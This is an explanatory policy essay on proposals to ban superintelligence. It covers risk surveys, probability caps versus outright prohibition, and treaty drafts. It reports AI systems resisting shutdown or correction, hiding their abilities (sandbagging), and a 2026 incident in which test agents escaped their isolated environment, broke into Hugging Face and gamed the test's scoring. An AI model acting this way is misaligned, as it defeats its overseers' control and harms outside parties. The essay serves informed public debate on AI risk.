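# Banning the development of superintelligence: prohibiting the act instead of limiting the risk

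## What superintelligence is and why a ban is proposed

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Outside testers do not yet accept any system as superintelligent, but several companies are trying to build ASI. Since 2023, some researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed that governments ban its development outright, by treaty or criminal law. They usually argue that a superintelligence could escape human control and that nobody could then undo the mistake.

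### Frontier AI, general intelligence and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier system in 2023 but is far behind the frontier now. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are levels of ability that don't depend on how a system compares with other AI systems. Roughly, an AGI would do what a competent person can do across many kinds of work, and a superintelligence would far outperform the best human experts.

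There is little consensus on what "AGI" or "superintelligence" means, according to Mint's *Is Big Tech's superintelligence narrative inflating the AI bubble?* OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by performance at jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The news site Cybernews, which polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, instead defined it by intellect, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says 22.3% of respondents thought AGI by that definition already exists. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence does. Legislators need a firmer definition, and the bills supply their own definitions of superintelligence.

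Almost every proposal to limit AI refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). During training, a program repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training data well. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word) and by the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 280 billion active parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are about the same, though OpenAI has never published a figure. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 1,600 years to do this, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips in a data centre. Compute appeals to people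 drafting rules because the chips and power lines it requires are easier to find than intelligence.

### Why some researchers expect to lose control

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field aims to build AI far smarter than all humans but does not know how to do that safely.

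The longer argument starts from how developers make these systems. They train a model and then look at how it behaves, rather than writing its goals line by line. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "AI is grown, more than designed", a remark quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. A model may therefore end up pursuing something close to what its makers wanted, but not quite the same. Being switched off or corrected would get in the way of nearly any goal, so a capable system has a reason to prevent both. The standard example is the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which gets rid of people because they might stop it. People can still switch off or correct today's models, even if the models resist. They might not be able to do so with a system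 that is much better than they are at planning, hacking and persuasion, and after one failure they could have no chance to try again.

Speed makes this worse. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people ever need to make. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Good added a condition, that the machine must stay controllable. Some systems can already propose and test changes to their own code, but the same paper notes that this does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

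In a less dramatic scenario, people could hand power to AI gradually, without a sudden takeover. David Krueger, head of the non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly let AI make decisions, including whom to kill in a war, and hand over more power as they automate more of the economy (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

Many researchers think all this unlikely or remote. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls fears of an unstoppable takeover overblown and worries most about a few companies controlling the AI through which everyone gets information. He also told AFP in early 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI by just scaling up ...", the large language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. More than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence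 (AAAI) took a similar view at the time, according to International Business Times' *Firms And Researchers At Odds Over Superhuman AI*. That survey predates the models of 2026, but 52.4% of respondents to the Cybernews poll still said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives 69.6% for superintelligence. The AAAI survey and the Cybernews poll asked different people different questions, so the gap between their results does not show a trend, but most respondents to both doubted that present methods are enough.

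Others suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt thinks that companies that have invested huge sums in AI benefit from calling it too dangerous for anyone else to run. This may well explain some of what chief executives say, but it is a poor explanation for the academics' warnings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many of the leading experts who have signed warnings about extinction are independent of the industry.

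I think the hardest objection for the pessimists to answer concerns the word "extinction."

A catastrophe that killed billions would not cause extinction if some people survived. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore argues that anyone who predicts extinction must also explain what would kill the survivors after institutions have collapsed. This narrows the claimed danger but does not eliminate it, since people could also survive but permanently lose control.

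### What researchers estimate

The broadest recent figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

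Respondents to the main question estimate the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording for the 2023 round, and Portfolio describes the later question in the same terms. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high estimates. When AI Impacts pooled three variants of the 2024 question (1,489 answers), 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

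Respondents were estimating the chance of extinction and permanent disempowerment together, and nobody can say how they would have split the two. People often leave out disempowerment when they cite this result, as Scher did in describing it as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The estimates are also judgements about an unprecedented event, so there are no past cases to check them against. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

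People at or close to those companies tend to give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, says about 50%. Nanda and Irving spoke in interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which acknowledges that it found its subjects through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

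Someone who gives a high estimate of the risk need not support a ban, or even a slowdown. When AI Impacts also asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 10% chance may also worry more about other problems, such as disinformation. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also reports, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question.

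### AI in 2026

All of those survey answers predate the models of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Tom's Hardware placed it about level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a widely used index of model ability. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that, once given a goal, Astra can fill in forms, build websites, and install and repair software largely on its own. It scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer but 41.4% on one of automating workflows with several steps. It is the first model OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them largely by itself.

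Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at Astra's launch that people may look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such claims, replied in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that Huang had given no evidence or definition, and that Astra does not meet conventional definitions of AGI.

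Much of the disagreement is about one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The same model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which removes that memory so that testers can compare models from different companies. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzle worlds lack the open-ended complexity of the real one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. On this evidence, Astra is a very strong learner in a narrow kind of environment. Whether that counts as AGI depends on the definition, but superintelligence would go beyond AGI under any of them.

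Two months earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting. This incident did more than any other to bring loss of control into public debate.

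OpenAI then invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports their main findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test awarded its scores and to outwit it. The attack did not require superintelligence or an ambition to rule anybody. It did show the first half of the argument for loss of control happening outside a laboratory puzzle, because many agents pursued a goal by means that their developer had not authorised and the people in charge did not notice in time. The second half of the argument, that humans could not recover, did not happen.

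Warnings intensified in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, but neither asked for a ban.

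### From a pause to a prohibition

The demand for a ban grew out of a smaller request. In March 2023, days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. The large developers continued training. That May, company heads and scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no remedy. Critics who saw no known method of controlling a superintelligence had no reason to expect that six months of work, or any other fixed period, would make the next system safe. In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent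 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), published a month later, is a full treaty draft based on the premise that halting the race would require the participation of every relevant company and government.

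## Forbidding an act versus capping a probability

A government that fears a catastrophe from AI can limit the risk a project may carry or forbid the project. Aviation and nuclear regulators estimate how likely an accident is and compare the estimate with a limit. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence want the law to forbid building it, however low the estimated risk. People easily confuse this ban with a demand that AI carry no risk.

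### Three kinds of rule

Let p be the true probability that a project causes a catastrophe, p̂ an estimate of it, and τ (tau) a legal limit. Lawmakers could then choose between:

- a probability cap, which permits the project if p̂ ≤ τ;
- a zero-risk standard, which permits it only if p = 0;
- a conduct rule, which forbids a described act whatever p is.

Nobody can observe p directly, so regulators who apply a cap have to rely on p̂, which often comes from the developer. A court that applies a conduct rule needs no estimate. It only has to establish that the defendant did the forbidden thing, so a careful developer is as guilty as a careless one, and the British bill accordingly rules out safety precautions as a defence. Four imaginary projects would fare as follows:

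| Project | Estimated risk | Cap of 0.1% | Zero-risk standard | Ban on building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hasty design | 5% | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Superintelligence, cautious design | 0.01% | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Narrow model that designs viruses | 1% | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Spam filter | One in a trillion | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

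A ban on superintelligence would not cover the virus model, which needs a separate law. A zero-risk standard would forbid even the spam filter, because nobody can prove that a risk is exactly zero.

The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958, is closer to a conduct rule than to the zero-risk rule lawyers often call it. Under the text that Merrill quotes, an additive cannot count as safe once it is "found to induce cancer" in people or animals. The clause does not cover a risky additive until someone finds that it causes cancer, but after that finding it applies even if the danger to people is negligible. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once tried to approve two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, whose estimated cancer risks were one in 19 billion and one in nine million. Both were below the agency's own threshold for a trivial risk, one in a million, according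 to Quimbee's *Public Citizen v. Young*. A federal appeals court held in 1987, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no exception for trivial risks, as the opinion on Justia records. Another court refused the same exception for pesticides, and Lexplug's *Les v. Reilly* mentions that Congress had been concerned about scientific uncertainty. Congress itself relaxed the rule in 1962, when it let farmers use cancer-causing additives in animal feed if no residue reached the edible parts, as the Office of Legal Counsel explains. The clause still matters, and Shaheen discusses it in connection with the FDA's recent order against Red No. 3 in food.

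### Proposed limits on the probability

Other industries have used caps for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these figures with practice in frontier AI, where companies mostly set capability thresholds. These are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, with no stated probability of harm.

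Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, wants a numerical limit on the risk of extinction from AI. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he reasoned that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that present systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Google's chief executive has put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, a risk that almost nobody would accept from a plane or a drug, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) remarks. That estimate is 10 million to 100 million times Russell's limit, so his conclusion understates his case.

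Koch writes in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell would make developers prove, before releasing a product, that the risk of losing control is below the limit. No frontier developer could prove that today, so a cap this low would act as a ban until one could. Russell has supported both approaches, since he also signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition.

The right number is far from obvious. In 2000 the physicist Adrian Kent examined fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. He started from British policy on nuclear waste, which in effect rejects a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. The world's population is more than a billion times larger than five, so Kent argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that an acceptable risk of killing everybody must be far below 10^-15 per year. If both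 men meant annual figures, Kent's limit is at least a million times stricter than Russell's, although both started from nuclear safety. Much of the difference is about values. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, thought that people's acceptance of a risk was inseparable from their perception of it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) revives this view by applying the question "How safe is safe enough?" to AI.

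Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made a more modest proposal in 2024. Companies would state how much expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) they accept and use that figure to set capability thresholds. They would still base most decisions on these thresholds, because risk estimates are less reliable.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to build common thresholds of this kind in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracted the harm that would have happened without AI. They used an outside estimate of about $500 billion for the world's yearly cybercrime damage, with a high end ten times its low end, but chose most of the other values as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any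 number. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed a threshold based on the rate of progress instead of modeling harm.

None of the leading developers had a probability cap when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies. Some had quantified the harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give the probability it would accept. Google DeepMind declined to set any acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considered its thresholds there exploratory. California's SB 53 likewise defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, but sets no maximum probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) still described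 a lack of widely agreed criteria for when a risk from AI becomes intolerable.

### When a flat prohibition works better

Legal theorists have long compared fixed rules with case-by-case judgment. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act ("do not drive above 55 miles an hour"), while courts give a standard its content afterwards ("do not drive too fast"). A good rule takes more work to write, but drivers and judges can then apply it easily, so the extra work is worthwhile when the same conduct comes up often. A rule also forbids some harmless acts and allows some harmful ones. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats precision separately from timing, which helps to classify a probability cap. Lawmakers fix the cap τ in advance, but somebody has to estimate the probability p again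 for every project, so a cap requires most of the work of case-by-case judgment.

Courts apply a standard after the act, and no courts would remain after human extinction. A standard is therefore unsuitable here, even though it might cost less than a rule, which would seldom be applied because only a few companies could try to build superintelligence. The realistic alternative to a ban is a licence, which regulators would have to grant or refuse before anybody had seen what the system does.

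American antitrust law has used both approaches for over a century. Courts judge most business agreements under a "rule of reason", weighing their actual effects on competition. But price-fixing between competitors is illegal *per se*, so prosecutors only have to prove the agreement, and defendants can't argue that their prices were reasonable. In *Northern Pacific Railway v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court explained that such agreements almost never do any good, and that banning them outright spares courts a long and often fruitless economic inquiry.

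By that reasoning, a flat prohibition is the better choice if the act is nearly always harmful and easy to recognise, and if judging each case would be slow and unreliable. The case for prohibition is stronger still if wrongly permitting the act does far more harm than wrongly forbidding it. But the comparison with antitrust also creates a problem for supporters of a ban, because courts condemn a practice outright only after long experience with it. In 2007 the Supreme Court stopped treating minimum resale prices set by manufacturers as automatically illegal, after economists had shown that such prices sometimes help competition. Nobody has any experience with superintelligence, so supporters can't show that building it is nearly always harmful. They have to argue from the flaws of case-by-case judgment and the harm a mistake could do.

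### What estimation errors do to a cap

An example shows how unreliable such judgment could be. Suppose that a project has a true 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, that the cap is 0.1%, and that errors in the risk estimates follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. About two-thirds of estimates would then fall within a factor of ten of the truth, between 0.5% and 50%. The true risk is 50 times the cap, or about 10^1.7 times, so the project passes only if the estimate is at least 1.7 standard deviations too low. This happens about 4.5% of the time. If ten companies run independent projects of this kind, the chance that none passes is 0.955^10, or about 63%, so the chance that at least one wrongly passes is about 37%.

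The result depends heavily on the size and direction of the errors:

| Standard deviation of the estimates | One project passes wrongly | At least one of ten passes wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 (half an order of magnitude) | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Factor of 10 | 4.5% | 37% |
| Factor of 100 | 20% | 89% |
| Factor of 10, with typical estimates ten times too low | 24% | 94% |

Risk estimates may be too low, because a developer that estimates its own risk profits from a low number and can keep revising its analysis until the number falls under the limit.

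Even so, the cap greatly reduces the risk in this example. If all ten companies went ahead without any rule, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 40%. With the cap and unbiased errors of a factor of ten, it would be about 2%, because few projects get through and each of those has a 5% chance of catastrophe. A perfectly enforced ban would reduce the chance to zero, but nobody enforces a ban perfectly, so the remaining risk would depend on how many covert projects escaped it.

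When estimates are good, a cap is the better rule. With errors of a factor of three, it wrongly permits the dangerous project only about once in 3,000 times. It also permits a project with a true risk of 0.01% about 98% of the time, whereas a ban always forbids that project and loses whatever it would have produced. A cap gives developers a reason to fund safety research, because they can get permission by making their systems safer. It also covers dangerous projects that no legislator thought to describe, such as the virus model. Regulators would still have to watch the total risk, since a hundred independent projects with a risk of exactly 0.1% each have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

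### The argument for prohibition in five premises

Showing that superintelligence is dangerous is therefore not enough to justify a ban, because a cap also deals with dangerous things. The full argument has five premises:

1. The harm is irreversible.
2. Nobody can credibly bound its probability.
3. Lawmakers can identify the act that would cause it.
4. Governments can enforce a ban on that act.
5. The benefits lost do not outweigh the risk averted.

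Governments can't learn from an accident if the harm is irreversible, and they can't trust a cap on its probability if nobody can bound that probability. These two conditions should be considered first, because they determine whether a less drastic rule than a ban would do. A ban would achieve little if courts couldn't recognise the banned act or if police and inspectors couldn't stop it, and the drawbacks of even a workable ban might outweigh its benefits.

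### Whether the harm is irreversible

Extinction and permanent loss of control are irreversible by definition. It is less clear that such a disaster would happen without smaller ones to learn from first. Stelling and colleagues point out that safety practice in older high-risk industries grew out of accidents, and that irreversible or global harm would remove this feedback. Russell compares building superintelligence to putting the whole world on a plane that never lands, has to work perfectly forever, and cannot be tested first.

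Yet Russell also describes disasters that people would survive, such as cyberattacks that bring down global communications or a small engineered pandemic. He told Whitworth that the head of one AI company thinks a Chernobyl-scale accident is the best anyone can hope for, because only that would make governments regulate. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much milder warning. If warnings like these reliably came first, governments could wait for a serious one and ban superintelligence then. They would be betting that the system behind the first serious accident was too weak to cause one that nobody survived, that they could agree on a ban in time, and that a capable system would not hide its abilities. Stelling and colleagues list such concealment, called sandbagging, among the reasons that learning from accidents may fail for AI.

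The premise is therefore true of the worst outcome but not of most failures of advanced AI. It supports a ban on systems that could plausibly cause that outcome much more strongly than it supports restrictions on less capable systems.

The irreversibility of an accident also does little by itself to justify a ban. Physicists ran the collider that worried Kent, even though the accident he feared would have been irreversible. They had evidence about its probability, because cosmic rays had struck the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it. Kent objected that a bound on risk can look reassuringly small and still be too high when everyone's life depends on it.

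### Whether anyone can bound the probability

Superintelligence has no such natural precedent, so a bound on its risk would have to come from analysis. The model is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study broke a reactor catastrophe down into smaller events, such as component failures and human errors, gave each event a probability, and combined the probabilities along every path to disaster.

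Capping a probability works if engineers can list the ways in which a machine might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that frontier AI does not meet that condition. The systems are general-purpose, they work in open-ended surroundings, and nobody can fully inspect how they reach a decision. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts don't even know all the outcomes to which they would want to assign probabilities. Surveys like the one by AI Impacts can't solve this problem, because they only collect researchers' opinions.

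Jackson and colleagues do not think the task is hopeless. In one method they review, assessors work through possible hazards in a fixed order, write down every assumption, and produce broad bands of risk. Another uses Bayesian networks, which represent how each step towards an accident depends on earlier steps. Analysts can update these networks as test results come in. Experts still struggle to supply reliable numbers for them, and most of this work concerns people misusing AI, where analysts at least know something about the attackers. For loss of control to a superintelligence, the premise looks true today, but it could become false, which favours a ban with a condition for lifting it over a permanent one.

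The lack of a credible bound on risk is a strong reason for prohibition only if the harm is also irreversible, so the argument needs both premises. Governments have allowed dangerous technology without such a bound before, since commercial reactors had been running for nearly two decades before the 1975 study. But a reactor accident leaves people who can investigate it and redesign the reactor.

### The probability judgment behind a ban

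Opponents can reply that a ban also depends on a probability. Legislators who forbid superintelligence but permit spam filters must believe that superintelligence is more likely to end in catastrophe. If nobody can estimate that probability, opponents can ask what justifies singling out superintelligence.

One argument for forbidding an act instead of capping its risk is that some things are intolerable whatever the odds. Jackson and colleagues find this claim in the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. But those weapons injure people when they work as intended, whereas the feared harm from superintelligence is an accident that may not happen, so its probability matters.

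A ban also requires a judgment about risk, but that judgment needs less evidence than one made under a cap. Regulators who license a project under a cap of 0.1% must be confident that the risk is below 0.1%, while legislators who ban a whole category only need to be confident that the risk is not small. An estimate of 5% that may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction is good enough for the legislators, since even 0.5% is a very large chance of extinction. Regulators could not use that estimate to show that a project meets Russell's limit of one in 100 million. Legislators also make their judgment once and can draw on everybody's estimates, while regulators under a cap would issue a long series of permits, and one wrong permit could be fatal.

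The case for a ban depends on at least the rough claim that the risk is not small, which sceptics such as LeCun would dispute. Supporters also need that claim to argue that averting the risk is worth the benefits lost, so they can't consistently call the probability wholly unknowable.

A ban's exceptions may also reintroduce numerical limits. *Taking control* (2023) proposes that frontier research continue in a secure international facility that keeps extinction risks "below an acceptable level". The facility's staff would have to choose a τ and estimate p, just as regulators would under a cap. Any government that bans superintelligence until it is safe would face the same problem, because someone would eventually have to decide what counts as safe enough.

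## Treaty drafts and public calls for a ban, 2023 to 2025

Campaigners and researchers published at least eight proposals to stop the development of superintelligence between March 2023 and November 2025. They range from a magazine article to a draft treaty with fifteen articles. Some would also forbid human-level AI, and one would let governments jointly build AI that it forbids everyone else to build. Most are vague about how the ban would end.

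### A moratorium without an end date

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, refused to sign it. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he argued that the letter asked for too little, though a six-month moratorium would be better than none.

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* demands an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Yudkowsky's reason was that nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improve. He considered an exception for AI trained only on biology, but was ready to give it up if it complicated matters. The article became notorious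 for proposing to let states destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

This moratorium forbids large training runs whatever their purpose, so it would have stopped the successors to GPT-4 without anyone having to define superintelligence. Yudkowsky did not name an institution to run it or a test for ending it. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, so "indefinite" seems to mean until someone solves that problem, rather than forever.

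### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would forbid everyone else to train models above a set amount of computing power, and would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs. Development of narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue. The paper called for "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship".

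Staff at the laboratory would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and redesign them so that people could understand and limit what they do. They would build something stronger only after proving the current version safe, and if they couldn't prove it, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Member states would share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to come first from narrow scientific tools. They acknowledge that a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller, safer model could leak, and that other developers could use it to make the largest models far more capable.

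Outsiders would face a conduct rule, while insiders would have something closer to a licence. The obvious weakness is that the laboratory would judge the safety of its own work. *Taking control*, a companion paper, would have world leaders and AI experts decide when development may resume, but the two groups could disagree.

A month later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) put the moratorium into treaty language. States would ban the development, possession and use of any system above a compute limit, for both civilian and military purposes. Developers of somewhat smaller systems would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and probabilistic risk assessments. The parties would review the limits every year in Geneva. The treaty would need only two ratifications to take effect.

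A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name, even if they need little computing power. Miotti defines human-level AI as AI with human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Some people would say that the models of 2026 already meet this definition, and a minority of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that models already met a similar one.

The draft also has a gap in how its restrictions would be lifted. The parties would negotiate to create an international agency, which could lift the compute limit once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy such systems safely. But this clause mentions only the compute limit. Read literally, it would leave the explicit ban on superintelligence in force, although the preamble clearly envisages building it one day. Negotiators of an actual treaty would presumably fix this.

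### Plans from 2024 and 2025

Andrea Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, the campaign group that published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. *A Narrow Path* first proposes national laws and regulators strong enough to keep anybody from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the arrangement from collapsing under rivalry between states, and scientists would use the time to work out how to measure intelligence and build powerful AI that people can control. The 20 years are a target, and the measures would not automatically expire at the end of them.

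ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* turned this into a campaign aimed at lawmakers, with draft bills for Britain and the United States. Its proposals include a ban on the "deliberate development" of superintelligence. The word "deliberate" raises the question of what would happen to a company that built it by accident.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, instead objects to AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts how proteins fold is highly intelligent but narrow, so it remains a tool. A system with all three properties could replace people, and Aguirre wants governments to "close the gates" to it with hard limits on computing power. Those limits would stay until states agreed internationally to raise them.

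In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the book's central claim, that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and current understanding would lead to human extinction. Even if true, this claim supports a ban only while the techniques and understanding stay roughly as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that puts nearly all advanced chips under international monitoring, and a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI methods. They set no formal test for ending these restrictions, though they hope that people with enhanced intelligence might one day solve the problem.

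### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is far shorter than any of these. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that lasts at least until scientists broadly agree that the development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". In a short introduction, the institute welcomes other AI tools. The Statement does not mention chips, training runs or research.

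The statement's brevity probably helped it attract people who agree about little else. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, alongside Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among the signatories, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on launch day. By late July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected through the same petition.

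The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, because people who sign a petition are not a representative sample. 64% wanted developers either to wait until somebody proves superhuman AI safe and controllable or never to build it. Only 5% supported the status quo of fast development with little regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports this as 64% agreement with the Statement, which slightly overstates the result. The figure combines people who would wait with people who would never build it, and respondents were not choosing between laws with known drawbacks. The poll's sponsor also organised the Statement. The poll is good evidence that few Americans like the status quo, but weaker evidence that most would support a particular ban.

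The main complaint about the Statement was that it was too vague to act on. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that lawmakers could not turn it into policy. It named no authority, inspection method or penalty, and legislators would still have to define superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so the Statement's defenders can reply that it was never meant to be a law. Some signatories would probably have refused to sign a text with a compute limit. As a next step, an essay in Persuasion proposes that the United States prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate an international agreement before better algorithms and chips make superintelligence projects too small to monitor.

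This is a fair defence of a petition, but it doesn't help a legislator who already agrees and wants to know what to vote for. MIRI published a detailed answer a month later.

### The purpose and structure of the MIRI draft

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to show how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. They admit that governments lack the political will to adopt the agreement, and present it as an end goal that states could reach in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

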